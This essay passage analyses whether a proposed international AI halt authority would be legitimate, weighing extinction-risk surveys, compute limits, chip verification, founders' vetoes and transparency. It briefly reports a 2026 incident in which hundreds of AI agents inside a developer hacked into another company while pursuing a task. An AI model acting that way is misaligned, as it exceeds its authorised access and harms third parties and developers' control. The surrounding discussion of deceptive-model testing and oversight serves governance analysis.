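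| Length of halt | p must exceed, if a catastrophe is as bad as losing 20 years of output | p must exceed, if it is as bad as losing 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 2.9% | 2.6% |
| 10 years | 9.4% | 3.9% |
| 30 years | 61% | 14% |

Twenty years of output is a low estimate of the loss from human extinction, though it might be reasonable for a catastrophe from which civilisation recovers. The costs of a halt hardly matter if it is as short as the one Vitalik Buterin wants from his signature scheme, but they could be enough to reject a halt that lasts for decades.

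The table understates the case for long halts in one respect, because it assumes that every halt removes half the risk, whatever its length. If researchers learned nothing about safety during a two-year halt, developers would face the same danger when it ended. A short halt requires little sacrifice but may not achieve much, whereas the coalition draft would give researchers much more time but require a much greater sacrifice.

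A halt would also do harm by delaying medicines. About 60 million people die each year. If the AI that a halt prevents would have averted a tenth of those deaths, a ten-year halt would lead to 60 million more deaths, as many as expected from a 0.75% chance of killing everyone. This alone would raise the 2.5% threshold to about 4.4%.

### What researchers think the risk is

AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* (September 2026) reports results from the largest regular survey of AI researchers. AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed people who publish at top AI venues about the future of the field since 2016. According to a Hungarian news report, Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the median respondent gave a 10 percent chance that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human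 power, up from 5 percent a year earlier. The mean was about 18 percent.

The spread matters more than the middle. The political commentator Richard Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, gives the quartiles as 1, 10 and 25 percent. In the invented example, they lead to different conclusions about the authority:

| Risk with no new body | Risk with the weaker body | Risk with the halt authority |
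|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.9% | 1.5% |
| 10% | 9% | 6% |
| 25% | 22.5% | 13.5% |

The authority is worse than doing nothing if we use the lowest-quartile researcher's estimate, but clearly the best of the three options if we use the median. Hanania concludes that the field can't agree on anything, so an outsider has no consensus to defer to. But this disagreement matters to a halt only when estimates fall on opposite sides of 2.5 percent. Someone who estimates 10 percent and someone who estimates 60 percent would both prefer the authority, at least before counting economic costs.

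Someone who considers every respondent equally credible should use the mean, because the risk under each arrangement rises linearly with p. The mean is higher than the median because some researchers gave very high answers, so the case for a halt would depend partly on a worried minority.

The survey has serious limits. AI Impacts invited 19,874 people, of whom about 10 percent replied, and people who worry about AI may have been more likely to reply. Across three versions of the question, 51 percent of respondents gave at least a 10 percent chance. If only a fifth of the people who didn't reply would have given that high a chance, the share among everyone invited would be about 23 percent. AI Impacts thinks researchers at the leading companies are probably underrepresented, since those companies now publish less. The answers also date from December 2024, before the incidents with AI agents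 in 2026.

Wording also affects the answers. In the 2023 survey, Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart found that between 38 and 51 percent of respondents, depending on the question, gave at least a 10 percent chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. None of these questions covers exactly the p in the example, the risk if nobody creates a new body. As one reader commented under Hanania's essay, some optimistic forecasts may already assume that governments will ban or curb the technology.

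Estimates from prominent individuals fall in the same range but are no better founded. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 percent. He called this a personal view and said the risk from present models is low, according to *'AI could kill all humans'* in Financial Express. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, told the BBC that 10 percent was not an unreasonable estimate. He added that "nobody knows how to estimate it", according to *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* in International Business Times.

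### The sceptics' case

A sceptic can reach a figure below 2.5 percent without thinking the idea is absurd. She might give a 20 percent chance that anyone builds superintelligence in the next few decades, a 20 percent chance that it would then have goals hostile to people, and a 30 percent chance that nobody could stop it. These multiply to 1.2 percent. Someone who answered 50, 40 and 50 percent would get 10 percent. Neither can check their estimates against past cases, because there are no past superintelligences on record.

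There are also reasons to distrust forecasts in this field. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, describes a tendency for forecasters to place human-level AI about 15 to 25 years away regardless of when they are asked, although the evidence comes from a limited dataset. In the AI Impacts survey, respondents gave even odds that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When the question was about automating every occupation, they gave even odds by 2098. The 56-year difference due to a change in wording suggests that respondents did not have a settled view of AI's future.

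Researchers who accept some risk also disagree about whether AI should slow down. When asked what pace of development would make them most optimistic about the next five years, 34 percent chose a faster pace, 29 percent the current one and 34 percent a slower one. Portfolio also mentions a separate study of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3 percent named existential risk as their main concern. This is consistent with the other figures, because someone can think that extinction has a 10 percent chance and still worry more about something more likely.

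Sceptics who put the risk below 2.5 percent must be more than 97.5 percent confident that things will turn out all right, and the events of 2026 make that confidence harder to justify. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reports that about 700 AI agents inside OpenAI hacked into another company that summer while trying to solve a problem. The incident showed that developers can lose control of agents they are testing. It did not show that such agents could kill everybody, so a sceptic may fairly keep a low estimate for the later steps in the argument.

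The deeper disagreement is about who bears the burden of proof. Scher and colleagues point out that governments strictly regulate dangers hundreds of times less likely, such as nuclear accidents. A sceptic can reply that engineers know how reactors fail, and that if every coherent story about extinction deserved a 3 percent probability by default, governments would have to build an authority for each one. This reply weakens as more of the people who build AI come to believe the story about it, but it still has some force.

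A halt might also be worthwhile because it could prevent lesser disasters. Scher and colleagues expect it to reduce the danger of war, mass unemployment and misuse by criminals. It would help with harms that require more capable models, such as new biological weapons. It would do much less to limit the spread of false information, which worried more of the AI Impacts respondents than misaligned AI did. Existing models can already produce false information, and the coalition draft leaves those models in use.

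### A limit that weakens every year

Even if p is high, the authority passes the first test only if it can prevent dangerous training. Its FLOP limit can become less effective as training becomes more efficient. If efficiency triples each year, as Scher and colleagues assume, a capability that now takes 10^24 FLOP to train, which is the coalition draft's limit, would take about 1.2 × 10^22 FLOP in four years.

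| Efficiency gain per year | FLOP needed after four years for what now takes 10^24 | Time this would take on 16 H100 chips | Years until 10^22 FLOP is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3-fold | 3.5 × 10^23 | 8 months | 18 |
| 2-fold | 6.3 × 10^22 | 6 weeks | 6.6 |
| 3-fold | 1.2 × 10^22 | 9 days | 4.2 |
| 5-fold | 1.6 × 10^21 | 1 day | 2.9 |

The third column uses 16 H100s, the largest cluster the draft leaves unmonitored. Such a cluster would now need two years to reach 10^24 FLOP. To preserve this two-year margin after four years of threefold annual gains, inspectors would have to monitor anything with more than a fifth of an H100's capacity, which is roughly the capacity of a high-end gaming card.

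The threefold rate is uncertain. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, released in 2025, is more capable than GPT-4 but took about 5 × 10^24 FLOP to train, less than half of what GPT-4 took two and a half years earlier. This confirms that efficiency has improved but gives only a low minimum estimate of the rate, because it doesn't show how little computation would now be enough to match GPT-4. Estimates based on pre-training also miss gains from better post-training and from letting a model reason for longer before it answers.

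The rate could rise if AI systems take over more of the research. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in September 2026 that internal results had made him more confident that progress could lead to AI systems improving themselves, as Financial Express reports. His essay is a judgment based on unpublished results and gives no rate for the table, but it is still a reason not to treat threefold as an upper limit.

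The ban would still have some use after four years, despite the falling requirement, because models trained with 10^24 FLOP today are not superintelligent. If superintelligence would take 10^28 FLOP with present methods (another invented figure), threefold yearly gains would bring it down to the ban's threshold in a little over eight years, and 1.3-fold gains would take 35 years. The coalition's restrictions on research may therefore contribute more to a long halt than its restrictions on chips, but they are also harder to verify and more dangerous to researchers' rights.

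The signature scheme has a similar limit. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, they would offset a 90 percent cut in computing power in about two years and a 99 percent cut, the most Buterin hopes for, in about four. His planned halt of one to two years fits within that period, and research would probably slow during the halt because developers would have fewer machines to experiment on.

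### Checking what chips are doing

Inspectors have to find the chips and, separately, find out what the chips are doing. Scher and colleagues would look for the chips using supply chain records, mandatory reports, intelligence work, power measurements and whistleblowers. The drafters are not confident that 100 hidden H100s would be found, and at full speed that many could finish a run of 10^24 FLOP in about four months. Finishing a run of 10^26 FLOP in the same time would take 10,000 chips, and a cluster of that size is much harder to hide.

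Verification works best against large training runs, but as efficiency improves, the same results take smaller runs. If efficiency triples each year for four years, what now takes 10^26 FLOP would take about 1.2 × 10^24, and 100 hidden chips could do it in under five months. The drafters believe that their proposal would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it today, but warn that advances in AI could undermine it. That warning seems right, and it is a reason to think the authority would be less effective the longer governments wait.

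Once inspectors had found chips, the coalition would first determine whether the chips were running existing models or training new ones. Ordinary training requires many chips to exchange large amounts of data to update one set of weights. Running a model doesn't change the weights and usually needs less traffic between groups of chips, so inspectors could measure or restrict that traffic. They could also keep records of jobs and rerun a random sample on a machine they trust. If 2 percent of an operator's jobs were disguised illegal training, inspectors would miss it 36 percent of the time if they reran 50 jobs, and less than 2 percent of the time if they reran 200.

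Some kinds of training are harder to tell apart from inference. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many answers, and a program adjusts the model's weights to make the high-scoring ones more likely. Most of the computation goes into producing the answers, which looks like inference, so an inspector would have to find out how the answers were used afterwards. Buterin's scheme avoids this problem because it doesn't distinguish between uses.

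### The alternatives of 2026

The second part of the standard requires comparing the authority with weaker arrangements that already exist. One is for companies to pause on their own. The Associated Press reported in September that OpenAI had paused training of its latest models until it had better safeguards. Such a pause needs no treaty and gives no foreign official any power, but a company that stops alone may fall behind. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the whole United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months, and that if China paused too, the next developer elsewhere would probably need a couple of years.

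At the end of September, President Trump and six technology companies signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors, according to the Associated Press. It covers several rivals at once, and auditors might discover dangers that a company had missed or played down. But the accord is voluntary, so a company could keep training after a bad audit, and it does not bind developers in China. The dialogue that the United States and China agreed to that month includes the two most important governments but gives nobody the power to stop anything. It is better seen as a possible step towards a halt than as an alternative to one, since these two governments would have to negotiate the halt.

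The European Union has the strongest legal powers. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, ten times the threshold for the coalition draft's ban. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand information about such models, evaluate them, fine their developers, and restrict or withdraw a model from the European market. Of the arrangements that Guey and colleagues compared, only the AI Act received a full score for having its machinery in place. But the Commission's main threat is to close the European market, so it would have little power over a company that trained a model in Texas and kept it out of Europe.

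A halt authority is meant to stop a determined developer anywhere in the world, and none of these measures would do that. Together they might still reduce the risk considerably. If four measures each independently removed a tenth of it, about 66% would remain (0.9⁴), a reduction of 34%. In the invented example, the authority would be better than this package only if p exceeded 6.4%. If governments could keep the package and add the authority, which would halve the remaining risk, the addition would be worthwhile once p exceeded about 3%.

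Some evidence suggests that measures short of a halt could substantially reduce catastrophic risk. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts judged 24 kinds of risk in late 2025. They gave 18 of these more than a 10 percent chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 under business as usual. With "pragmatic mitigations", the number fell to five. But a risk that dropped from 11 to 9 percent would no longer have been counted, and the experts treated a financial loss of $100 billion as a catastrophe. The five remaining risks included dangerous capabilities and weapons, which a halt mainly targets.

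It is less certain whether an authority would add to existing efforts or displace them. *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) warns that an ineffective central institution can block better ones. It also describes how negotiators of environmental treaties have avoided trade measures for fear of conflicting with the World Trade Organization. European officials might similarly stop investigating models that a halt authority had approved. If the authority's inspectors did poor work, people could end up less safe than before.

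Cihon and colleagues raise two further difficulties. A central body usually has to choose between wide membership and strict rules, and a halt needs both. Central bodies are also slow to set up. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change took three years to negotiate and another eight to enter into force. If half of the risk from AI arose before the authority began work, and the authority then halved the rest, it would remove only a quarter of the total. In that case, p would have to exceed 6.7% for the authority to beat the original weaker body, and the authority could never beat a package that removed 34%.

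The present arrangements have an advantage over a halt authority because they already exist. A halt authority does not yet meet Scherz's test of feasibility, so its absence does not discredit the Commission or the American auditors. The comparison would become important once governments were willing to build something stronger and had to decide how strong to make it.

### A body that verifies but cannot halt

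A more serious alternative would have the coalition's inspectors but no power to give orders, so nobody could use it to switch off a competitor's data centre. It would track chips, check what they were being used for and report any run above an agreed limit to all its members, and each government would decide how to respond.

Scher and colleagues describe AI developers as stuck in a collective action problem, and note that Elon Musk has explained his participation in the race by saying that superintelligence would be built without him anyway. If most governments and companies would stop as long as they could be sure that the others had stopped, reliable inspections would provide most of what a halt requires. But inspections would not restrain a government that wanted superintelligence for its own sake, or a company convinced that its model was harmless.

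Suppose that a verifying body would remove 30% of the risk but add 0.2 percentage points, perhaps because inspectors would leak secrets that speed up a rival. If the halt authority's figures stayed the same, it would be better only if p exceeded 4%. If the verifying body removed 40% of the risk, p would have to exceed 8%. A researcher at the median of the AI Impacts survey would still slightly prefer the authority, but the economic costs of a longer or stricter halt could easily reverse that preference.

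Speed is the best reason to want the stronger body. A report is useful only if governments can act on it before the run ends. They might have four months to deal with a run of 10^26 FLOP on 10,000 chips, but less than two weeks if the operator used 100,000 chips at the same efficiency. Members could partly solve this by agreeing in advance on what each would do after a bad report. A government that had promised to cut the power to any illegal run on its territory would not need an international off switch, but the other members would have to trust it to keep that promise.

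The choice can also wait, because the coalition would have to rely on inspections until on-chip controls were ready, and so would begin as something close to a verifying body. If most members stopped illegal runs promptly when inspectors reported them, the case for adding a remote switch would be weak. If several ignored the reports, that would be good evidence that verification was not a satisfactory alternative, and would strengthen the halt authority's claim to comparative benefit.

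### Interpreting a quiet decade

Suppose a halt authority has operated for ten years and no catastrophe has happened. Its defenders could say that it prevented one, and its critics could say that there was never any danger. Both explanations fit the absence of a catastrophe, so that absence is very weak evidence for one over the other.

Suppose someone initially gives a 20 percent chance that the danger is real. If it is real, she puts the chance of a catastrophe within ten years at 50 percent without a halt and 5 percent with one. If it isn't, nothing will happen either way. After a quiet decade, her estimate that the danger was real should be about 19 percent if there was a halt and about 11 percent if there wasn't. The more effective the halt, the less she learns from a quiet decade about whether the danger was real, and if the halt removed all of the danger, she would learn nothing.

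Comparative benefit is hard to judge for the authority because, as Buchanan and Keohane acknowledge, the criterion requires knowing what the feasible alternatives would have done. People can work that out for some institutions. The Montreal Protocol, for example, restricts chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, and scientists can measure those chemicals in the atmosphere and calculate how much ozone would have been lost without the treaty. Nobody has a comparable model of superintelligence. The most direct test would be to build a superintelligence, which the authority exists to prevent.

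The losses from a halt are partly invisible for the same reason. Nobody can name the patients an undeveloped medicine would have cured, or say how much richer the world would have been without the halt. Opponents could exaggerate these losses as easily as officials could exaggerate the catastrophe they averted.

Inspectors can count the illegal runs they find, and can test themselves by having a member state hide a cluster. Finding nine out of ten such clusters would show that the halt was being enforced, but not that it was needed. To judge the need, researchers could use models below the compute limit to study whether hostile behaviour becomes more common as capability grows, and whether their methods for preventing it keep working. This evidence would be useful but not conclusive, because results from small models might not hold for much larger ones.

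The authority could make such evidence more convincing by announcing beforehand what would count against the halt. For example, it might commit to raising the threshold if researchers detected deliberately planted deception in 99 percent of test models for three years in a row. Cihon and colleagues recommend sunset clauses and periodic renegotiation to keep central institutions from becoming rigid. If the halt expired unless members renewed it, its defenders would have to produce new findings for each vote, and years without an incident should not be enough to win renewal.

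## Institutional integrity

Under the Complex Standard, an institution has integrity if its conduct roughly matches its announced goals and procedures. Buchanan and Keohane look for a pattern of egregious disparity between the two, so one corrupt inspector or a few late reports would not be enough to fail. A coalition that announced a worldwide ban on large training runs and then let its founders' armies ignore it for years would clearly fail.

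Comparative benefit measures the good an institution is doing now, while integrity is evidence about what it will do later. A halt authority might prevent dangerous training this year only because chips happened to be scarce, while its staff skipped half the inspections its rules required. It could do as much good this year as a diligent authority, but nobody should expect it to keep working once chips became plentiful. Buchanan and Keohane think a failure of integrity shows that key officials are untrustworthy or grossly incompetent, and that the institution has no way of correcting them. They also expect an institution with integrity to stay effective if its goals change. This matters for a halt authority, which might one day have to switch from enforcing a ban to supervising its end.

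A record of disparity seriously calls an institution's legitimacy into question. The presumption against an institution is stronger when its own procedures predictably undermine its goals. This doesn't require misconduct, since even honest officials would undermine the goals by following such procedures. But "predictably" has to mean more than "possibly", since someone could abuse almost any power. The presumption is fair only where somebody would have the means and a strong motive to turn the procedures against the institution's goals.

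A weakness of the criterion is that it measures an institution against its own promises, so founders can make it easier to meet by promising very little.

### Oil, loans and uranium

While Iraq was under UN sanctions in the 1990s, the Oil-for-Food Programme let its government sell oil under strict controls to pay for food. The programme was supposed to prevent malnutrition without relieving the pressure on Saddam Hussein. Iraq sold $64.2 billion of oil to 248 companies and bought $34.5 billion of humanitarian goods from 3,614 companies. Buchanan and Keohane, citing the independent inquiry of 2005, report that more than half of the companies paid illegal surcharges or kickbacks to Saddam and his associates. At least one senior UN official also profited.

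The goods presumably helped a great deal, so the programme might have passed a test of benefit. But more than half of the several thousand companies involved made illegal payments, so a few dishonest people cannot be the whole explanation. For Buchanan and Keohane, the most damning charge is that neither the Security Council's oversight bodies nor the Secretary-General's office followed the UN's own accountability procedures. Those procedures might have exposed the corruption.

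An institution can lose integrity without anyone taking a bribe. The International Monetary Fund lends to governments on condition that they carry out agreed policies, but the political scientist Randall Stone found that in the 1990s it systematically relaxed enforcement for countries with rich and powerful patrons. A halt authority would face the same temptation. If inspectors found an undeclared cluster in a country close to the United States, the Executive Council could act under the coalition draft only if both founders agreed, so American reluctance would be enough to prevent action. Each founder might also learn to go easy on the other's friends in return for leniency toward its own.

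The International Atomic Energy Agency is a closer precedent, because Scher and colleagues model their Council on its board of governors. In 2004 South Korea admitted that its scientists had secretly enriched about a fifth of a gram of uranium, and inspectors also looked into an undeclared plutonium experiment from the early 1980s. The board expressed serious concern but did not formally find South Korea in non-compliance or refer it to the Security Council. It did find Iran in non-compliance in 2005, and voted in February 2006 to report Iran to the Security Council.

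The board had good reasons to treat the two countries differently. Iran had hidden a much larger programme for nearly two decades, whereas South Korea's experiments were small and its government cooperated. These differences justify different consequences, but they don't settle whether each country had broken its agreement. The board considered that question together with how to respond, which invited the suspicion that it was protecting an American ally. A halt authority could reduce such suspicion by having its technical staff publish their factual findings before any government discussed penalties.

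The vote to refer Iran was 27 to 3, with five abstentions. The Council in the coalition draft acts by consensus, so under its rules one member's objection would have stopped the referral.

### Inspecting a founder

Under the coalition draft, inspectors would already be at declared data centres, so challenge inspections matter mainly for undeclared sites. Any member may request one. If the Council approves, the host country must grant access within 24 hours, and until then officials may search people and vehicles leaving the site. The host also has a say in choosing the inspectors, and it need not accept more than twenty challenge inspections a year.

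The Council's approval requires consensus. If China asked to inspect a suspected site in Nevada, the United States could refuse, and China could likewise refuse an inspection in Xinjiang.

Requiring consensus favours whatever happens when the Council does nothing. This is safe for declared training runs in the approval band, which cannot begin until the American and Chinese inspectors both agree. But it is dangerous when someone suspects a secret site, because nobody can inspect it until both governments agree, and a founder could use its veto to protect a run it is hiding.

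Scher and colleagues took their challenge inspections from the Chemical Weapons Convention, but the Convention has the opposite default. Under the Convention, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the Executive Council vote within twelve hours to stop it, and neither the requesting state nor the suspected state may vote. Even with this rule, no member requested a challenge inspection in the Convention's first 25 years.

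The drafters reply that the United States and China would each run their own verification. The Coalition Technical Body must give both of them everything it learns, unfiltered. Members may not interfere with one another's satellites or other remote sensing, and they must offer whistleblowers asylum. An American veto would keep Chinese inspectors out of the building in Nevada but would not stop China from watching the power lines or recruiting an engineer. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) gives this reply some support, finding that states could probably verify many AI agreements without speculative advances in technology, even under pessimistic technical and political assumptions.

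The reply works better for the founders than for anyone else. Kenya would have no right to the unfiltered data. If the United States cheated, Kenya would find out only if China chose to announce it, and would then have to decide whether to believe China. Scher and colleagues also concede that a government may be unable to gather intelligence on activity inside a rival's military facilities, where a founder would probably hide a project. If both founders were cheating, each might keep quiet about the other.

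A veto would do less harm if using it looked like an admission of guilt, which would depend on how often an innocent founder refused inspections. Suppose outsiders see a 10 percent chance that a suspected site hides an illegal project, and a guilty founder would always refuse. If an innocent founder would refuse 60 percent of the time to protect military secrets, a refusal should raise the outsiders' estimate only to about 16 percent. If it would refuse 5 percent of the time, the estimate should rise to about 69 percent. Inspectors could make refusals more revealing by letting the founder cover unrelated equipment, which would give an innocent one fewer reasons to refuse.

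The founders' privileges do not in themselves breach integrity. Scher and colleagues state openly that power in the coalition reflects geopolitical realities, and an institution doesn't break its word by practising an inequality it has announced. But the coalition's main goal is to stop anyone from building superintelligence, and the two governments that can block inspections are also the two best placed to build it. A founder with a secret project would have both the means and the motive to block inspections, so the stronger presumption applies to the veto. Independent verification weakens that presumption but doesn't remove it, because it depends on the founders' rivalry to make up for a gap in the coalition's own procedures.

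The simplest fix is to adopt the Convention's rule that a state under suspicion may not vote. Because the Council has only two members, this would let each founder inspect the other at will, and either might use inspections to harass its rival or collect secrets. The cap of twenty inspections a year would limit such abuse.

### Armies and favoured laboratories

The draft allows the Technical Body to vary its checks between data centres. The body should consider how likely a site is to be used for AI and how sensitive it is for national security. Sensitive sites might have more automated monitoring and give foreign inspectors less access. Scher and colleagues expect that some armies and intelligence agencies will want no monitoring at all, and they admit that unequal checks could damage the agreement if members thought them unfair.

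The two considerations can conflict. An army's data centre with 20,000 AI chips would be among the country's most sensitive sites and among those most capable of illegal training, and the draft does not specify which consideration should prevail. In *Vitalik's new article*, a translation of his essay, Buterin (2025) expects governments to resolve such conflicts by exempting their armed forces and the companies that work closely with them.

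The coalition draft does have a safeguard. Operators must switch off hardware that inspectors cannot verify, with no exception for armies. But each founder can veto the Technical Body's decisions, presumably including a decision that its own army's data centre had failed verification.

Lighter checks, such as power meters and limits on the traffic between chips, might reveal as much as a visit would. The coalition could let the methods vary between sites but require the same level of confidence at all of them. If inspectors needed a 95 percent chance of detecting an illegal run at a commercial site, they would need the same chance at an army base. An army that could not accept methods this reliable would have to keep its chips switched off.

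Carve-outs raise a different problem because they permit training that the ordinary rules forbid. The Director-General decides which activities are safe enough, subject to either founder's veto. The Council appoints him for four years, can renew his term once, and can recall him. A Director-General who wanted a second term would have a reason not to disappoint either founder. The founders could also approve each other's projects in exchange, which a laboratory in Indonesia could not do because it would have nothing to offer them.

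Outsiders could look for favouritism as Stone did, by checking whether powerful friends predict lenient treatment. Suppose the Director-General approved 48 of 60 applications from the founders' laboratories but only 30 of 60 from others. If he were equally likely to approve either group's applications, a gap that large would arise by chance less than one time in a thousand. The founders' laboratories might simply have submitted safer projects, so an auditor would still have to compare similar applications. If each group had submitted only ten applications, approving eight and five would be weak evidence of favouritism. Granting fewer exceptions therefore endangers the halt less but makes it harder to tell whether the authority grants them fairly.

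### Thirty days of emergency rules

The coalition draft does not restrict the Director-General's thirty-day emergency power to tightening the training thresholds. If intelligence agencies reported a secret project in a country outside the coalition, he might raise them so that American and Chinese developers could build a defence against it.

Under an emergency order that relaxed the rules, a developer with 100,000 H100 chips could complete a run of about 2.6 × 10^26 FLOP in thirty days, some 260 times the ordinary limit. The developer would still have the model after the order lapsed. An order that wrongly tightened the rules would usually do much less lasting damage. It would therefore be safer to let the Director-General tighten the rules in an emergency but never relax them.

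The draft also doesn't forbid him to issue the same order again when it expires. Twelve orders in a row would mean nearly a year under rules the Council had never approved. The draft could close this gap by barring him from repeating any order the Council had not confirmed.

### Deciding when the halt is over

Scher and colleagues intend the halt to last until AI development is no longer catastrophically dangerous. They leave the exact conditions for lifting it open, but suggest these could include a record of success in alignment research, an established consensus that methods for aligning superintelligence work, strong controls on misuse and proliferation, and a globally monitored development project. World leaders might also want to deal with unemployment, concentrated power and geopolitical instability first.

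The legitimacy standard is much stricter for military action than for the compute halt. An attacker must commit to stopping once its published conditions are met, so the coalition would have to say what would end a single air strike but not what would end its ban on large-scale training.

Leaving the conditions open makes it easy for the authority's goal to drift. If each of the four conditions independently had a 70 percent chance of being met within twenty years, the chance of meeting them all would be 24 percent. Adding the three social and political conditions would reduce this to 8 percent. Each addition might look reasonable by itself, and officials who liked running the authority could keep it going without breaking a rule.

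An institution can change its goals without losing its integrity. Buchanan and Keohane expect the goals of global institutions to change as people learn more, and mass unemployment might be a good reason to slow AI down. But governments that had joined to prevent extinction would then be bound by an authority over economic policy. If the Council wanted such a power, it should propose it as a new goal and seek members' agreement, rather than treat it as another condition for ending the halt.

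The Council might also end the halt too soon. The American and Chinese governments could decide that alignment was solved just when they were ready to build a superintelligence together. They would be judging the safety of a project that they expected to gain the most from. Without published criteria, other countries could object that the decision was reckless, but they could not show that the Council had broken its word.

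The drafters have a good reason to be vague, since nobody yet knows what evidence would show that superintelligence is safe. Criteria written today might prove too easy or impossible to meet. Medical researchers, who face a milder version of this problem, register a clinical trial's main outcome before the trial begins, and if they change it later, readers can see what they changed and when. The Council could likewise publish provisional criteria before the halt starts, and revise them with a stated reason and a year's notice. Revisions that make the halt easier to end should not take effect until independent scientists have reviewed them. To keep developers from training models merely to pass the tests, the authority could publish the standard but keep the test questions secret.

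### One approval for every owner

Vitalik Buterin's signature scheme would prevent most of this favouritism, because its signatures cannot be limited to particular machines. Officials would have no exemptions to trade, and an official who wanted to help one laboratory would have to let all its competitors run too.

The signers could still favour somebody through their timing. If one company had just finished training a powerful model and its rival was two weeks from finishing, a halt would stop both companies' machines but help only the first company. A halt would also help a government with a large stock of chips made before the scheme began, since those chips would keep running. An outsider could not easily tell either halt from an honest one, because the order would be the same for everyone.

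Uniform treatment also does not prevent a government or company from capturing the signers through funding, appointments or threats. Because the hardware needs all three signatures to run, capturing one body would be enough to cause a needless halt, while preventing a necessary halt would require capturing all three. If each body independently had a 10 percent chance of being captured, there would be a 27 percent chance that at least one was, and a 0.1 percent chance that all three were. If any two signatures were enough to run the hardware, the chance of a captured majority would be about 3 percent, and that majority could cause a needless halt or prevent a necessary one. In practice the risks would not be independent, since one powerful country might fund all three bodies.

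Buterin's rule is reasonable if a missed halt would be far worse than a needless one. But it does not specify when the signing bodies should refuse, so it gives them no goals or procedures to violate. A captured body could withhold its signature to benefit a rival without breaking any promise. To make a breach detectable, the bodies would have to publish their grounds for refusal before the scheme began and cite one of those grounds each time they refused.

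### Making a breach visible

Some rules in the coalition draft already set specific time limits, so anyone with access to the dates could count the breaches. A government that faces an accusation must acknowledge it within 36 hours and provide clarification within five days. Members must update their registers of large chip clusters at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving AI chips. Failures to protect a "sensitive" site appropriately, or to exempt only what is safe, are much harder to count.

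Automatic expiry would help with these vaguer powers. Each exemption or arrangement for lighter checks could end after a year unless the Council renewed it in a recorded vote, with reasons. The consensus rule would then make favouritism harder, because the ordinary rules would return if the founders disagreed or did nothing. A government that wanted to protect a favoured laboratory would have to do so openly each year. Automatic expiry would be more dangerous for the ban itself, because inaction could restart the AI race.

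Buterin wants the halt to last no more than two years, so his scheme needs an expiry date. Manufacturers could design the security chip to stop requiring signatures after 104 missed weeks. The chip would need a clock that owners could not tamper with, and governments would have to agree on any further restrictions before the halt expired. If they failed to agree, the machines would restart even if the danger remained. That is a serious drawback, but without a time limit, one captured body could extend the halt indefinitely.

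Deadlines and expiry dates still depend on someone checking them. The inquiry into Oil-for-Food published its main findings in 2005, about two years after the programme ended, and the officials who should have acted earlier were inside the UN. A halt authority would need auditors whom neither the founders nor the Director-General could appoint or dismiss, and they should work to a fixed schedule rather than wait for a scandal. If officials broke the rules in one decision out of twenty, auditors who examined sixty decisions at random would have about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one breach, but they would need a larger sample to show a pattern.

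## Transparency about decisions and evidence

Auditors inside a halt authority could see its files, but the companies it stopped, the governments without a vote and the public could not. Under the Complex Standard, the authority's right to rule depends partly on what these outsiders can learn.

Buchanan and Keohane argue that accountability requires standards, information about whether officials meet them, and people who can penalise officials who don't. Narrow transparency means giving usable information to the people who already have the power to penalise. The information must be reasonably easy to obtain, compiled and explained, and delivered to those people, who must also have a motive to use it. For example, a government that could dismiss the authority's head would learn little from 40,000 pages of unexplained power-meter readings.

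Broad transparency extends to people without an official role, who may think the standards are wrong or the wrong people enforce them. A governing council might receive flawless reports on whether every training run stayed below 10^24 FLOP, but those reports would not include officials' reasons for choosing that limit. A doctors' association that wanted a higher limit for medical models would need to know those reasons.

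Broad transparency also requires officials to publicly justify at least their more controversial and consequential policies, early enough for critics to respond. Critics must be able to judge whether the justifications are convincing, whether they fit the standards officials are supposed to meet, and whether those standards should change.

Buchanan and Keohane suggest adapting the "notice and comment" procedures of national law. An American agency normally publishes a proposed rule, invites comments and answers the significant ones before the rule takes effect, though it can act first in an emergency. This procedure would suit the coalition draft, under which the Director-General's emergency changes lapse after thirty days unless the Executive Council approves them. The Director-General could publish a change on the first day, take comments for two weeks, and send the Council answers to them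 before it decided.

### Judging what outsiders can't see

A journalist who asks the authority how many applications it rejected can easily tell whether it answers. It would be harder for her to find out directly whether the authority treats small countries' laboratories fairly, because she would need the applications, the evidence about each one and the expertise to compare them.

In their proxy argument, Buchanan and Keohane use broad transparency as a stand-in for the three substantive criteria, because outsiders can detect a refusal to answer more easily than the failings it may conceal. If an institution persistently refuses to cooperate, that alone creates a presumption that it is illegitimate.

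The used-car analogy comes from the economist George Akerlof. The owner of a sound car gains by letting a mechanic examine it, because a good report raises the price, so a buyer can infer from a refusal that the car is probably bad. This inference works only if honest sellers have no reason to refuse. An honest authority does have a reason, because someone who inspected a banned algorithm could then use it. Honest and corrupt authorities would both refuse, so a refusal is almost no evidence of corruption.

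The analogy still works for facts that an honest authority could safely disclose, such as how many runs it paused last year, which rules it applied and how long its reviews took. If the authority refused to give even these, the journalist would be in the same position as the car buyer. She can therefore learn more about its honesty by asking for harmless facts than by demanding its most sensitive files.

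Buchanan and Keohane accept that openness can do harm. They cite the political scientist David Stasavage, who found that negotiators who bargain in public tend to posture, which makes talks more likely to collapse. But they still want a "very strong but rebuttable presumption of transparency". Better public discussion can correct the harms of too much openness, they argue, while citizens have no democratic way to respond when unaccountable officials act in secret.

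That argument applies better to an embarrassing memo than to a training method, because discussion can put a misleading leak in context but can't make readers forget how to build a dangerous model. The presumption should therefore be easier to override for dangerous methods than for any other part of the authority's work.

### Four kinds of secret

A halt authority would hold at least four kinds of information that it might reasonably want to hide.

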